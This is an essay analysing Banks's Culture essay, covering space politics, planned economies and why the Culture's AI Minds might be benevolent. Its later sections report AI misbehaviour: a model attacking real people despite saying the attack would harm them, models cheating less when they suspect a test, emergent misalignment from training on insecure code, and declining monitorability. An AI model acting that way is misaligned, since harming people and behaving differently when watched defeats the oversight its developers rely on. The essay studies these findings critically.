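# Iain M. Banks's "A Few Notes on the Culture" and its benevolent AI Minds

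## The essay and its case for a society without money or states

"A Few Notes on the Culture" is an essay by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks (1954–2013) about the Culture, the imaginary civilisation in which he set most of his science fiction. In it, Banks explains why people living in space might do without governments, why he preferred economic planning to markets, and why very intelligent machines might choose to live alongside humans.

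Banks wrote literary novels as Iain Banks, starting with *The Wasp Factory* in 1984, and added the middle initial for science fiction. The Culture books run from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). Hind (2012) counts ten of them in *The Culture*, while the *Biography* on Banks's official website gives the number as nine. The books share a setting but no continuing plot. In an interview with the scholar Jude Roberts, published in *Strange Horizons* (Roberts, 2014), Banks recalled that the British science fiction of the 1970s had struck him as gloomy and the American as too right-wing. He described the Culture as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons".

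Ken MacLeod, a friend and fellow Scottish writer, posted *A Few Notes on the Culture* for Banks on 10 August 1994 to rec.arts.sf.written, a discussion group on Usenet, a network of text forums that predated those on the web. Banks (1994) writes in a chatty tone and begins by telling readers that the Culture "doesn't really exist". He ends with a cosmology of universes nested like the layers of an onion and arranged around a doughnut, which he calls "impressive nonsense", and his copyright notice invites people to tear the text to shreds. But he plainly means some of the essay. He presents his case for planning as a personal conviction, and he thinks AI is probably inevitable for our own species, unlike the faster-than-light travel in his plots.

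### The Culture and its machines

The Culture consists of some thirty trillion people, spread thinly through the galaxy. Seven or eight humanlike species formed it about nine thousand years ago, when their ships and space habitats banded together to become independent of the states and companies they had grown out of. The Culture has no money and almost no law. Goods are so plentiful that nobody needs a paid job to get them, a condition known as post-scarcity.

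The thirty trillion include machines. A drone is an independent AI of roughly human intelligence. A Mind is far more powerful and runs a starship or a large habitat. The ship is to the Mind much as a body is to a brain. AI researchers would call a Mind a superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Their term for making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people want or what is good for them is alignment. Banks uses neither term in the essay, but he gives reasons why Minds would cooperate with humans.

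Most of the Culture's people live on Orbitals, ring-shaped artificial worlds about three million kilometres across, whose spin holds everything against the inner surface. The Hub, the AI (often a Mind) that runs the Orbital, sits at the centre of the ring.

Contact is the part of the Culture that studies other civilisations and sometimes intervenes in them. Its secret service, Special Circumstances, does the covert and morally doubtful work. The novels often focus on this work because, as Spufford (2013) observes in *Iain M Banks' Universe*, Banks wanted to go on telling dark stories and had to push utopia into the background to do it. In the essay, he describes that utopia directly.

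### Why space might favour anarchy

Banks begins with how geography affects political power. On a planet, power depends on holding territory, and a government can surround a rebellious town and starve it out. A ship or habitat in space has to supply itself with nearly everything, so a distant state or company has little to withhold from it, and a habitat with engines can also leave.

The rulers could still attack, and the habitat would probably lose because life support is complicated and exposure to vacuum is deadly. But destroying the habitat would also destroy whatever the rulers hoped to get out of it. A massacre might not frighten the remaining rebels either, since Banks supposes that a state that kills a hundred rebels ends the day with two or three hundred new ones. He exempts the most single-mindedly repressive regimes, which is a large exemption because those are the regimes rebels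 would most need to beat.

Banks admits that early rebellions could fail. When people have only just begun living in space, rebels must use ingenuity and courage against the state's means of control, and he assumes that the state has won this contest before. He argues that the chance to rebel will come again, and that the rebels "need only triumph once" while the repressors have to win every time.

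This arithmetic works if the odds hold steady. If each uprising has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, 45 uprisings have about a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one success. But if the rulers learn from each revolt, so that the chance halves each time from 5 per cent, the total chance of success stays below 10 per cent, however many uprisings follow. Banks gives no reason to expect steady odds rather than shrinking ones. His argument also requires a free habitat to stay free, and physics offers some support for this. Cockell (2015), in *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth*, summarises a calculation by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues that people who leave early enough, at a fraction of the speed of light, can never be caught, but this also gives a tyrant a motive to colonise everything first.

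Inside each habitat, Banks expects the shared danger to bind people together. Because everyone depends on everyone else and on the machinery, he thinks that over generations they would develop a different attitude to property from the one people have on planets. He sums up the result as "socialism within, anarchy without", and claims that in the long run it would come about whatever economic system the settlers brought with them.

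Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, starts from much the same facts as Banks but reaches a much darker conclusion. His 2008 *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* predicts that space will nurture "some of the most appalling tyrannies" that humans can devise. In the later book, Cockell distinguishes external tyranny, imposed by outsiders, from internal tyranny, which develops within a group. He agrees with Banks that space offers an escape from the external kind. But settlers depend on whoever makes their oxygen. Safety requires rules and supervision, people must conform to survive, and a dictator or a well-meaning committee can use that dependence to control everyone.

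Novelists have explored both outcomes. In the same volume, Stephen Baxter describes his own novel *Ark*, in which a starship's crew tries military command, then government by consensus, then rule by a strongman, and ends up under a woman who controls the life support and wants only obedience. He also discusses Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), in which lunar colonists overthrow their Warden. They succeed because the colony's central computer, which has become sentient and taken their side, controls the air and disables the Warden's complex by cutting off its oxygen.

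Cockell does not think tyranny is certain. Cockell (2022), introducing his book *Interplanetary Liberty*, proposes designing settlements to guard against it, for instance by splitting up the oxygen supply so that nobody can coerce a settlement by controlling a single plant. Cockell (2009), in *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State*, also calls for institutions that encourage competition and break up monopolies, which is nearly the opposite of what Banks would prescribe.

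Cockell has the stronger argument. Banks gives decent reasons why an outside ruler would lose control of a habitat, but dependence on one's neighbours is as compatible with a dictatorship as with a commune. Which of them arises probably depends on how many separate sources of air there are and how easily people can leave. In the finished Culture leaving is easy, and up to a tenth of the population may be travelling in space at any one time. Yet a single Hub runs or helps to run each Orbital's essential systems, so the residents are safe only if the Hub is kind. Banks also says that survival in space eventually becomes routine. Shared danger can no longer hold people together at that point, so he falls back on education, which has to remind people regularly that their comfort took work and still needs upkeep.

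### Planning, markets and what a planner can know

Banks then says that a planned economy can be more productive and more moral than a market. He calls this view "profoundly unfashionable", writing less than three years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

Banks's moral argument is that a market cannot distinguish matter that happens to be out of use from the prolonged suffering of conscious beings. An idle machine and a destitute person look alike in the price system because neither is buying anything. One could tax the rich and support the poor, but he thinks corrections drastic enough to cure the fault would probably cripple the efficiency that is the main argument for markets. He offers no evidence for this, and a defender of the welfare state would reject it.

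Banks bases his argument about productivity on a comparison with evolution. Markets, like natural selection, try everything and keep what works, whereas intelligence can look further ahead, choose a goal and work towards it. He compares the market to a lamp, which throws light in every direction, and planning to a laser, which concentrates it. He says planning would need the "continual, intimate and decisive participation of the mass of the citizenry", a condition he thinks no real planned economy ever met. Citizens would have to help choose the goals, design the plans and carry them out.

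The standard objection to central planning is half a century older than the essay. Socialists had argued that a well-informed planning board could set prices and production targets for a whole economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) replied that no board could ever be well enough informed. Much of the knowledge an economy runs on is local and short-lived. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Statistics leave out such details because compiling them means lumping unlike cases together.

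Prices avoid the problem. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them know, or need to know, why the price rose.

Banks's condition partly answers this objection, because if the people on the spot help to make the plan, it will include some of what they know. But a vote on whether to build more ships does not show which ship has room this afternoon. Mass deliberation is also slow, and Hayek thought the economic problem was mainly one of adapting quickly to change.

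Advanced AI offers planners a better reply. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that it weakens Hayek's objection in two ways. Machines can record know-how that used to stay in people's heads, and they can process far more information in one place. Their model compares a firm in which headquarters owns the assets with one in which N local managers do. Three more quantities matter:

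- λ (lambda) is the factor by which joint direction raises the value of each party's effort.
- α (alpha) is the share of that value, before any gain from joint direction, which a manager could get working alone.
- K is the number of assets headquarters can keep track of.

When the managers are alike and their knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is sure to produce more if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

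With a hundred managers and an α of one half, if headquarters can follow only ten assets, coordination has to multiply the value of effort about fifteenfold before the formula guarantees that centralising is better. If AI lets headquarters follow all hundred, a factor of about one and a half is enough. When the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred at all, local ownership is better, which is Hayek's answer. The model describes firms whose members work for a share of the proceeds, so it applies only loosely to a society without money.

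Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favour decentralisation. One is that signals take time to travel, so even an economy run entirely by AI would leave many decisions to local machines, especially across the distances of space. This suggests planning within each habitat and independence between them, which is roughly the Culture's arrangement. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn, however, that centralising economic power can also centralise political power.

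Hayek still has defenders, some of them in the AI industry. In 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines said that lack of intelligence is not why central planning fails (*Wall Street Journal*, quoted in DBx 2026). Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning but maintains that the core of Hayek's argument survives.

The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* adds that some economic knowledge does not exist until somebody takes a risk, a problem that more computing power does not obviously solve. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they wanted one. No planner could have learned of that preference beforehand, because the product helped create it.

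This seems right as far as it goes, but it is an argument for experiment, which does not always need a market. Banks leaves room for chance in his plan. In a society where materials are extremely plentiful, anyone could build a Walkman and see whether people picked it up. Prices would also measure what people will give up for it, but that measure matters less as people have to give up less.

According to Banks, the Culture has moved beyond planning to an economy so bound up with the rest of life that it hardly needs a separate name. Its limits are imagination, manners and a dislike of waste. Someone may have a private starship, for example, but most people will think it wasteful, and such disapproval partly replaces prices as a limit on consumption. This reduces Hayek's problem but doesn't quite eliminate it. He pointed out that even a single mind with complete information would need to give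 each scarce resource a numerical value to compare its uses. The Minds presumably do something similar for anything still scarce, using values that are in effect prices, though nobody has to pay them.

### Work that exploits nobody

Banks claims that the Culture's wealth doesn't depend on exploiting people or machines. He says any job can be automated with a machine well below the level at which consciousness becomes possible. The computer that runs a factory would astonish us, but to a Culture AI it is a "glorified calculator", and using it wrongs no one because it isn't conscious. Where a job does need an intelligent supervisor, the work is light and interesting enough that humans and AIs do it for pleasure. The Culture can adjust the amount of supervision to suit the number who want to do it, which Banks thought important because people hate to feel useless as well as exploited.

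Banks still held this position when Roberts interviewed him sixteen years later. He told her that the things that do the Culture's dirty work are little more than computers controlling mindless robots, and cannot suffer or even get bored.

The conclusion follows easily if the factual claim is true, but that claim requires a lot. Useful drudgery must never need the kind of mind that can suffer, and someone must be able to tell which machines have such minds. Instead of arguing for this, Banks offers a comparison, saying that the factory computer is no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a fruit tree. But the insect may escape exploitation because it is feeding itself and would visit the flower anyway, while a factory computer has no such purpose of its own. Whether the computer is exploited therefore depends entirely on whether it is conscious, and Banks gives no test for that.

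### How much room there is

Banks's argument begins with territory, which, judging by his figures for Orbitals, a space-dwelling people would have little reason to fight over. He calculates that the matter in one Earth would make 1,500 full Orbitals, each with twenty times Earth's surface area and room for up to about 50 billion people. Together they could hold up to about 75 trillion people, two and a half times the Culture's entire population. Housing everyone in the Culture would take 600 full Orbitals, or two-fifths of Earth's matter.

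Banks's figures are mostly consistent. A ring ten million kilometres round and a thousand wide has an area of ten billion square kilometres, or about twenty Earths. Fifty billion people on it would live at a density of 2.5 billion per Earth, which roughly fits Banks's statement that the Culture would consider the Earth of 1994, with about 6 billion people, overcrowded by a factor of two. The figures for the ring's spin are less exact. A ring three million kilometres across that produces Earth's gravity turns once in a little under 22 hours; for a 24-hour day it would have to be about 3.7 million kilometres across.

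An Orbital needs far less matter than a planet for each square metre of living space because of its shape. Nearly all of a planet's matter lies deep underground, where it serves the inhabitants only by supplying gravity. An Orbital gets its gravity from spinning, so it needs only a floor. On these figures, the floor weighs some 400 tonnes per square metre, against about 12 million tonnes for Earth. The Culture would not take a planet apart for material anyway. Banks reckons that clearing away the comets and asteroids that might hit an Orbital almost always yields enough material to build at least one.

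Banks concedes that atomic bonds may not be strong enough to hold such a ring together, since its rim would move at more than 100 kilometres a second. Smaller habitats would keep most of the advantage because they are also shells rather than solid balls, and a smaller ring needs less strength to hold together at the same gravity.

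## Why the Minds would be benevolent

Life on an Orbital is safe only while the Mind that runs it wishes the residents well, so Banks has to explain why it would. He does so in a few paragraphs scattered among remarks on education and exploring the galaxy, and he hedges a lot.

### Machines that might refuse to help

Banks first considers whether machine minds are possible, and sorts the objections into three. The first is that living things, perhaps only carbon-based ones, have some special field or influence that no machine can copy. He calls this "neither impossible nor likely". The second is that self-awareness belongs to a supernatural soul that science can never understand. He finds this equally improbable, though he notes that he writes as an atheist. The third is that matter cannot become self-aware. He leaves readers to spot the problem with this, which is that they are self-aware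 and made of matter.

Banks's joke about self-aware readers is a good one, but it refutes less than it seems to. A believer in souls can agree that matter is never self-aware and attribute the reader's awareness to the soul. Someone who thinks awareness needs living cells can accept that readers are self-aware matter and still deny that silicon could be. So Banks's answer to the last objection works only if the other two are false, and he dismisses those as unlikely. All three objections also concern consciousness, but what a machine does to people depends on its abilities and goals, which it could have without being aware of anything.

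Banks then asks whether the machines would cooperate. He grants that real AIs may refuse to have anything to do with humans, but if they do deal with us, he thinks it "quite possible" that they would agree to help the civilisation they came from. He also remarks that the design of their software may be "amenable to optimization in this regard". Most of the alignment problem lies in that optimisation, and Banks doesn't say how it would work or how anyone would know it had succeeded. In his interview with Roberts, he said that debates about the nature of AI were "jumping the gun", though probably still worth having as preparation.

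Banks writes that AIs have designed the Culture's other AIs for nearly all of its history, within parameters he calls very broad. The designers give them a desire to live, to experience things and to understand, and make their own thinking rewarding to them. Humans in the Culture need good works to feel useful, but in the AIs an equally strong desire for experience largely replaces that need. The galaxy can satisfy that desire for a very long time, because the Minds know the laws of physics thoroughly but are far from having mapped everything those laws have produced.

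Banks dismisses the well-known fear of von Neumann machines, which build copies of themselves that build more copies. Unless something stopped them, they could eventually turn the universe into copies. Starting from a single one-tonne machine, they would need only 73 doublings to reach the mass of the Earth. Banks thinks an AI would find turning the universe into copies mad and, worse, boring, because interest comes from turning the unknown into the known, and a uniform universe would have nothing left to discover. He suspects that only humans fear such machines, because we half share the obsessiveness behind them.

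### Intelligence, design and policing

These passages suggest three explanations of the Minds' good conduct, which are easy to confuse. Great intelligence may bring goodness with it, the designers may have given the Minds good characters, or the Culture may correct and contain the Minds that turn out badly. The difference matters to anyone who wants to build such a machine. If intelligence is enough, the builders needn't worry about the machine's goals. If goodness depends on design, they have to get the design right. Policing works only if there are already enough well-behaved Minds to do it.

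In the passage about parameters, Banks plainly supports the idea that the Minds are benevolent by design. He also supports the idea that policing keeps them benevolent. He says the Culture's way of creating AIs leaves a small number with personality problems, like those of its human megalomaniacs and misfits, and that such a machine can choose cooperative redesign, a more limited role or supervised exile. He offers hardly any support for the idea that intelligence makes the Minds good. He comes closest when he says that a uniform universe would be "anathema to any self-respecting AI", which covers all AIs and not only the Culture's, but an AI that hates uniformity could still be cruel.

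*Excession* (1996) is one of the harder cases in the novels. In it, an informal group of Minds manages the Culture's response to a mysterious alien object. Some of its members believe they have a moral duty to curb the Affront, a species that systematically treats its subjects and its own females with cruelty. They secretly manipulate the Affront into stealing mothballed Culture warships, so that the theft will justify a war. Other Minds would never have agreed to this, so even highly intelligent Minds can evidently disagree about whether it is right to trick a people into war. All the Minds could still have wanted the cruelty to end and differed only over the means, but a shared design would explain that agreement at least as well as their intelligence would.

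The book also casts doubt on policing, since the conspirators belong to the group handling the emergency. Another ship, the *Sleeper Service*, is an Eccentric, the Culture's word for a Mind that has become a bit odd and lives at the edge of its society. It has nominally left the Culture, and it turns out to have 80,000 warships. A third, the *Grey Area*, reads people's minds without permission. Other Minds regard this as taboo and shun the ship, but they don't stop it.

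These failures look worse at the Culture's scale. According to Banks, the largest ships have at least the abilities of a large state, and a faction that broke away before one of the Culture's wars still has millions of ships. If one Mind in a hundred thousand went bad, a fleet of five million would contain fifty bad Minds.

In *Look to Windward* (2000), AIs built without their makers' cultural bias Sublime at the first opportunity, meaning that they leave the material universe for another form of existence. Banks told Roberts that Subliming was ultimately "a selfish act", and that the Culture puts it off to stay and make the physical universe a better place. Together, these remarks imply that an unbiased intelligence would leave, and that the Minds stay to help because their makers passed on some of their own attachments. This is the best evidence that Banks himself thought the Minds inherit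 their goodness.

Two readers of the novels strengthen that impression. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, finds that the Minds, though very different from humans, resemble them in several ways, including their highly developed emotions. The blogger Boris the Brave (2025), in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, points out that the books contain many superintelligences outside the Culture that don't share the Minds' values. If intelligence produced those values, these other superintelligences should have them too.

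### Whether a clever machine would get bored

Outside fiction, the usual objection to relying on intelligence to make a machine benevolent is the orthogonality thesis. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. That skill is as useful for making paperclips as for curing diseases, and it doesn't determine which to pursue. A machine whose only goal was to copy itself would use its intelligence to copy itself faster, and it would keep that goal even if it worked out that Banks would find this boring.

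The thesis shows only that a machine could have strange goals however intelligent it is, not that the machines people actually build will have them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has complained that the Culture leaves its humans without much purpose. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagined a mind with almost all of our values except boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. On this view, humans happen to value avoiding boredom, and a machine will share that value only if something about how it is made instills it.

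Exploring helps a machine find better ways of doing things, so a defender of Banks could reply that any capable machine has to be curious. But a machine that is curious only for this reason will explore only while exploring is useful. Suppose its best method makes 100 copies a day, and testing a new method takes a day in which it makes none. If each test has a one in a hundred chance of finding a method that makes ten more copies a day, the expected gain is a tenth of a copy for each remaining day. Testing is therefore worthwhile if the machine has more than about 1,000 days left. Once the untried methods no longer look promising, the machine has no reason to keep testing, and it makes copies until the matter runs out.

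The Culture's AIs are different because their designers made them want experience and understanding for their own sake, so the argument from boredom may well hold for Minds. But Banks is wrong to extend it to every AI, as he partly admits when he says that von Neumann outbreaks occasionally occur in the galaxy, probably by accident. He thinks they don't last because they meet beings with "a more rounded wit", who alter the machine's software a little and make friends with it. This answer again relies on policing, in a galaxy that already has Minds. The first civilisation to build such a machine would have no Minds to call on, and at one doubling a year the one-tonne machine would reach the mass of the Earth in 73 years.

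### Whether clever minds converge on morality

A more ambitious defence of the Minds is that intelligent beings might come to agree about right and wrong, just as they tend to agree about arithmetic, whatever their origins. Banks was drawn to a similar view. He told Roberts that what we call human values are "more like sentient values", among which he included empathy, altruism and the relief of suffering. He also hoped that people might invent AIs "smarter and more decent than we are". If decency belongs to sentient life in general, a Mind might have it no matter who built it.

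For this to work, there must be moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent mind must discover them, and the discovery must change what it wants. The last condition is the main difficulty, because people often know that something is wrong and do it anyway, and it's not obvious why a machine would be more likely to act on its conclusions. Bostrom went further and argued that orthogonality could hold even if everyone who fully understood moral truth were motivated by it, because a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

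An incident in July 2026 gives a small, real example of a machine whose stated knowledge didn't restrain it. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The model attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

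A believer in convergence could fairly reply that these models aren't yet intelligent enough, or that saying something will cause harm is different from understanding why harm matters. But without an account of how much intelligence is enough, no example could count against the theory, and a developer could hardly rely on it.

### What curiosity leaves out

Even a machine that endlessly sought variety might not care about people, because wars, epidemics and experiments that ruin their subjects' lives are also interesting. It might keep humans around because they are surprising, but it would then have a reason to replace them with anything more surprising that it could make from the same matter.

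In the novels, a Mind's search for interesting things can also lead it away from people altogether. Minds can simulate whole universes in their imaginations, a pastime they call Infinite Fun Space, and some become so absorbed in it that they stop paying attention to physical reality.

Something besides curiosity must therefore keep the Minds attached to humans. In the novels, the Minds' makers also give them general benevolence and match each Mind's temperament to its job, so warships enjoy controlled destruction. But the essay's list of design parameters doesn't mention caring for anybody, even though the Culture could not do without it.

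It is also unclear whether a designer could add benevolence as neatly as one more item on the list. Developers today shape a model's character mostly by training it on examples, and the effects can spread well beyond what the examples cover. Betley and colleagues (2025) took safety-trained models and trained them further on coding tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code, but also began to behave toxically when given general prompts. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't arise when the training code was secure, or when the researchers presented insecure code as educational.

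The educational version shows that flawed code alone doesn't cause the damage. The models may have learned something more general from the examples, such as what kind of assistant would slip an unsuspecting user bad code. If so, traits are linked, which makes it hard to adjust one without changing others. Decency might spread from a few examples in the same way, which could be good news for Banks, but an experiment in spreading bad behaviour can't establish that.

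### Founders' values and the threat of force

The Culture also has to keep its values intact while AIs design AIs for nine thousand years. If a new generation took over the designing every century, and each handover had a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the values, they would have only about a 40 per cent chance of surviving all ninety handovers. Either the Minds pass on their values far more reliably than that, or something corrects the Minds whose values drift.

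Boris the Brave thinks that force does the pulling. In *Excession*, Minds occasionally drift far enough to go rogue, and the Culture destroys them. This suggests that Minds can't, or won't, check one another's motives before any harm occurs. Yet they carry on making new Minds, so they must consider the arrangement stable. The blogger's explanation is deterrence: a Mind with deviant goals can predict that it would lose a fight against the established Minds, so it behaves acceptably or leaves. The values of the founding Minds have in effect become permanent, a condition known as value lock-in. (Boris the Brave suspects that the Minds have shaped the human population to suit them as well.)

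On this reading, lock-in would explain why the Minds choose not to simulate sentient beings although they could, why they intervene in other civilisations with a strangely light touch, and why they refuse to Sublime. The refusal to Sublime doesn't need this explanation, since Banks gave Roberts a moral reason for it. Some lock-in does seem necessary to explain how the Culture stays recognisable for so long. Rule by force is harder to reconcile with the essay. The Peace faction split off because it rejected a war, the rest let it go, and many of its members never came back. A regime that depended on force would probably not let millions of ships leave.

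Still, the freedom to leave does little to change the values of those who stay. If the founders made a moral mistake, their successors might carefully preserve it. Under deterrence, a kind Mind and one that merely expects to lose a fight would also behave the same way for as long as the others remained stronger, so nobody could tell them apart by watching.

### Good conduct under test

Developers already have a version of this problem. They judge a model's motives partly by how it behaves in tests, and models have become good at recognising tests. If a model behaves well when it suspects it is being watched, developers learn little about what it would do unwatched. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind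 the report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

Suspicion sometimes appears to change behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

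Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs that awareness of being in a test had shaped a real choice. It found them in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, or even whether they became better or worse.

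*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and false descriptions had opposite effects on its performance. So a test can make a model look worse or better than it is, and the result partly reflects the model's guess about what the tester wants.

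The Minds could not easily solve this problem by reading one another's code. In *Matter* (2008), every Mind writes its own operating system, which helps protect it from hostile takeover and presumably makes it just as hard for a friendly Mind to inspect.

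## Who holds power, and what people are for

If even another Mind can't easily check a Mind's motives, the people who live under that Mind might want a way to overrule it. The Culture holds votes, so in theory they can.

### Votes, manners and slap-drones

In the essay, Banks says that anyone can call a vote on any issue at any time, and that every citizen has one vote. On a local question, any human or machine that can reasonably claim to be affected by the result may vote. People argue their positions on a public information network, where Banks thinks an individual has the most influence. A Hub or another supervisory machine usually carries out the decision. The humans involved serve mostly by rota, as liaison officers rather than executives, because the Culture holds that the more someone wants power, the less of it they should have.

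Manners take the place of law. People may stop speaking to someone who behaves badly, stop inviting them to parties, or mock them anonymously on the network. The worst crime is murder, which for an AI victim means the total loss of its personality. The Culture offers a murderer treatment and assigns a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for the rest of their life to make sure they never kill again. If a parent maltreats a child, people close to the family may supervise the child's upbringing, usually with help from a Mind or Hub and after a small vote.

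Banks also describes how the Culture could detect problems without a vote. Its people can change sex over about a year, so if women had better lives than men, more people would become women, and the imbalance would reveal the unfairness. Similarly, if most people chose to spend most of their time drugged, that would be a sign that the society's reality needed improving. But these signals only help if those who can fix the problem want to fix it.

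Banks writes that humans aboard the Culture's starships rank somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites", since the Mind can run the ship without help from the humans and drones on board. People often quote the phrase as if it described all humans in the Culture, but most live on Orbitals, and he doesn't apply it to them. Still, a Hub runs each Orbital, so its residents may not be much more necessary than a ship's passengers.

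### What a vote can change

People can have a lot of freedom and no power. A good hotel lets its guests do as they like and leave when they like, but gives them no say in how it's run. So we can ask whether the Culture lets people live without interference, whether it lets them leave, and whether their votes bind anyone more powerful than they are.

Passengers on a ship have plenty of freedom but little power. Banks says the nature of a ship limits what people can usefully vote on, though "even the most arrogant craft at least pretend to listen" when guests suggest adding parkland or taking a detour to watch a supernova. If a ship can get away with pretending, the vote doesn't bind it, and the remedy for passengers who object is to leave.

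The freedom to leave the Culture is also limited, because Contact can still intervene after people go. A megalomaniac may acquire a starship (one without an AI) and leave to become emperor of some backward planet, but Contact is free to follow and do whatever it thinks appropriate to stop them from harming anyone there. This is easy to defend, since the planet's inhabitants have rights as well, but Banks leaves the judgement to Contact and mentions no vote or appeal. Other people renounce the Culture to join a civilisation that offers the rewards they want. They lose access to Culture technology, and Contact supervises their arrival so that they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals. It may also interfere later.

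The Peace faction is the best evidence that votes matter. Just before the war with the Idirans, a fanatically religious species, the Culture's ships and habitats voted independently on whether to fight, and the minority declared itself neutral. War is about as large a question as a society can face, yet the losing side didn't have to obey the result. But Banks doesn't say how much the Minds influenced the vote, or what happened to people whose own habitat voted against them. An example of the Minds giving way after citizens outvoted them would settle the matter, but the essay doesn't include one.

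The Culture probably does not meet the condition Banks set for a planned economy, which was that the mass of citizens should take a continual and decisive part in it. Their part is continual, because anyone can call a vote, but it may not be decisive. On an Orbital of 50 billion people, the Hub's vote counts the same as anyone else's. But the Hub is also the library, the general information point and the switchboard, and it usually carries out the result, so it can influence both what people know before they vote and what happens afterwards. Even if the Culture has moved beyond planning, as Banks could argue, citizens need a decisive say all the more when the machines in charge are much cleverer than they are, because people will find it harder to notice if the arrangement stops serving them.

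### A liberal utopia or a managed population

In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, the literary critic Alan Jacobs (2009) writes that "all power remains in the hands of the omnipotent and omnibenevolent Minds". He reads the Culture as liberalism on the largest possible scale, a "liberal Utopia" in another commentator's phrase, where people live however they please, with no laws and nothing we would call a government.

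Jacobs thinks the Minds also influence how people think. The Minds invented the Culture's language, Marain, to shape its speakers' consciousness. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone notices that Gurgeh, a Culture game-player visiting a cruel empire, changes when he spends most of his time speaking the local language. The Minds do less well with outsiders. In *Look to Windward*, Contact secretly encourages an egalitarian movement among the Chelgrians, a caste society descended from predators, causing a civil war that kills billions. Jacobs infers that, unless Banks was being careless, the Minds can manage people who speak their language and use their drugs but are much worse at predicting anybody else.

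Banks conceded some of this the following year, in his interview with Roberts. He said that Marain embodies "encouragements to think clearly and rationally", and so isn't really culturally neutral. On the Chelgrian war, he said that nobody gets it right every time, and that the Culture admits its mistake and learns from it. He also said that technology in the Culture, meaning technology that can't think or feel, is "absolutely at the command of the humans", as well as of the drones and Minds. Nobody seems to command the Minds themselves, which he described as "running the really complicated stuff".

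Jacobs quotes the essay but doesn't discuss its ballots, which make the Culture at least formally democratic. Raven recently announced, in *cultural critique commencing*, a plan to reread all of Banks's science fiction with Jacobs as a guide. Raven thinks Jacobs's liberal reading explains why both left-wing fans and technology magnates admire the Culture, since both are closer to the liberal centre than they would like to believe.

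The blogger Boris the Brave charges that somebody has manipulated the Culture's population. His evidence is how alike its people are. They come from several species and outnumber us by about 3,700 to one (he says five orders of magnitude, but it is less than four), yet their cults and subcultures are tame, and even a misfit like Gurgeh shares nearly all of the Culture's values. He suspects genetic changes more than propaganda, because genetic changes would make it safe to raise Culture citizens in other societies.

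His best argument is that in a society without scarcity, somebody could raise an army of clones, isolate them and teach them to do the same, yet no such group has overrun the Culture. A community of 1,000 people that grew by 1 per cent a year would pass thirty trillion in about 2,400 years, and the Culture is nine thousand years old. Something must have held such groups back, though it needn't have been a secret programme. Many of the children might leave, and a growing sect would need new Orbitals, which the Minds could decline to build. Refusing would still be a form of control, but a much milder one than redesigning people.

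The essay only partly supports the blogger. He says that the Culture apparently has no sociopaths and must recruit an outsider when it needs one, whereas Banks mentions murderers, megalomaniacs and a few antisocial citizens whom Special Circumstances employs. But Banks also says that virtually everyone carries the results of genetic manipulation, and he jokes about asking readers to accept a humanoid species with "no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry". He told Roberts that our own species probably has to change its genes to have any chance of utopia. Banks thus comes close to accepting the blogger's factual claim. He leaves open whether people chose the changes for themselves, and in the essay he deliberately doesn't tell the history of the Culture's formation.

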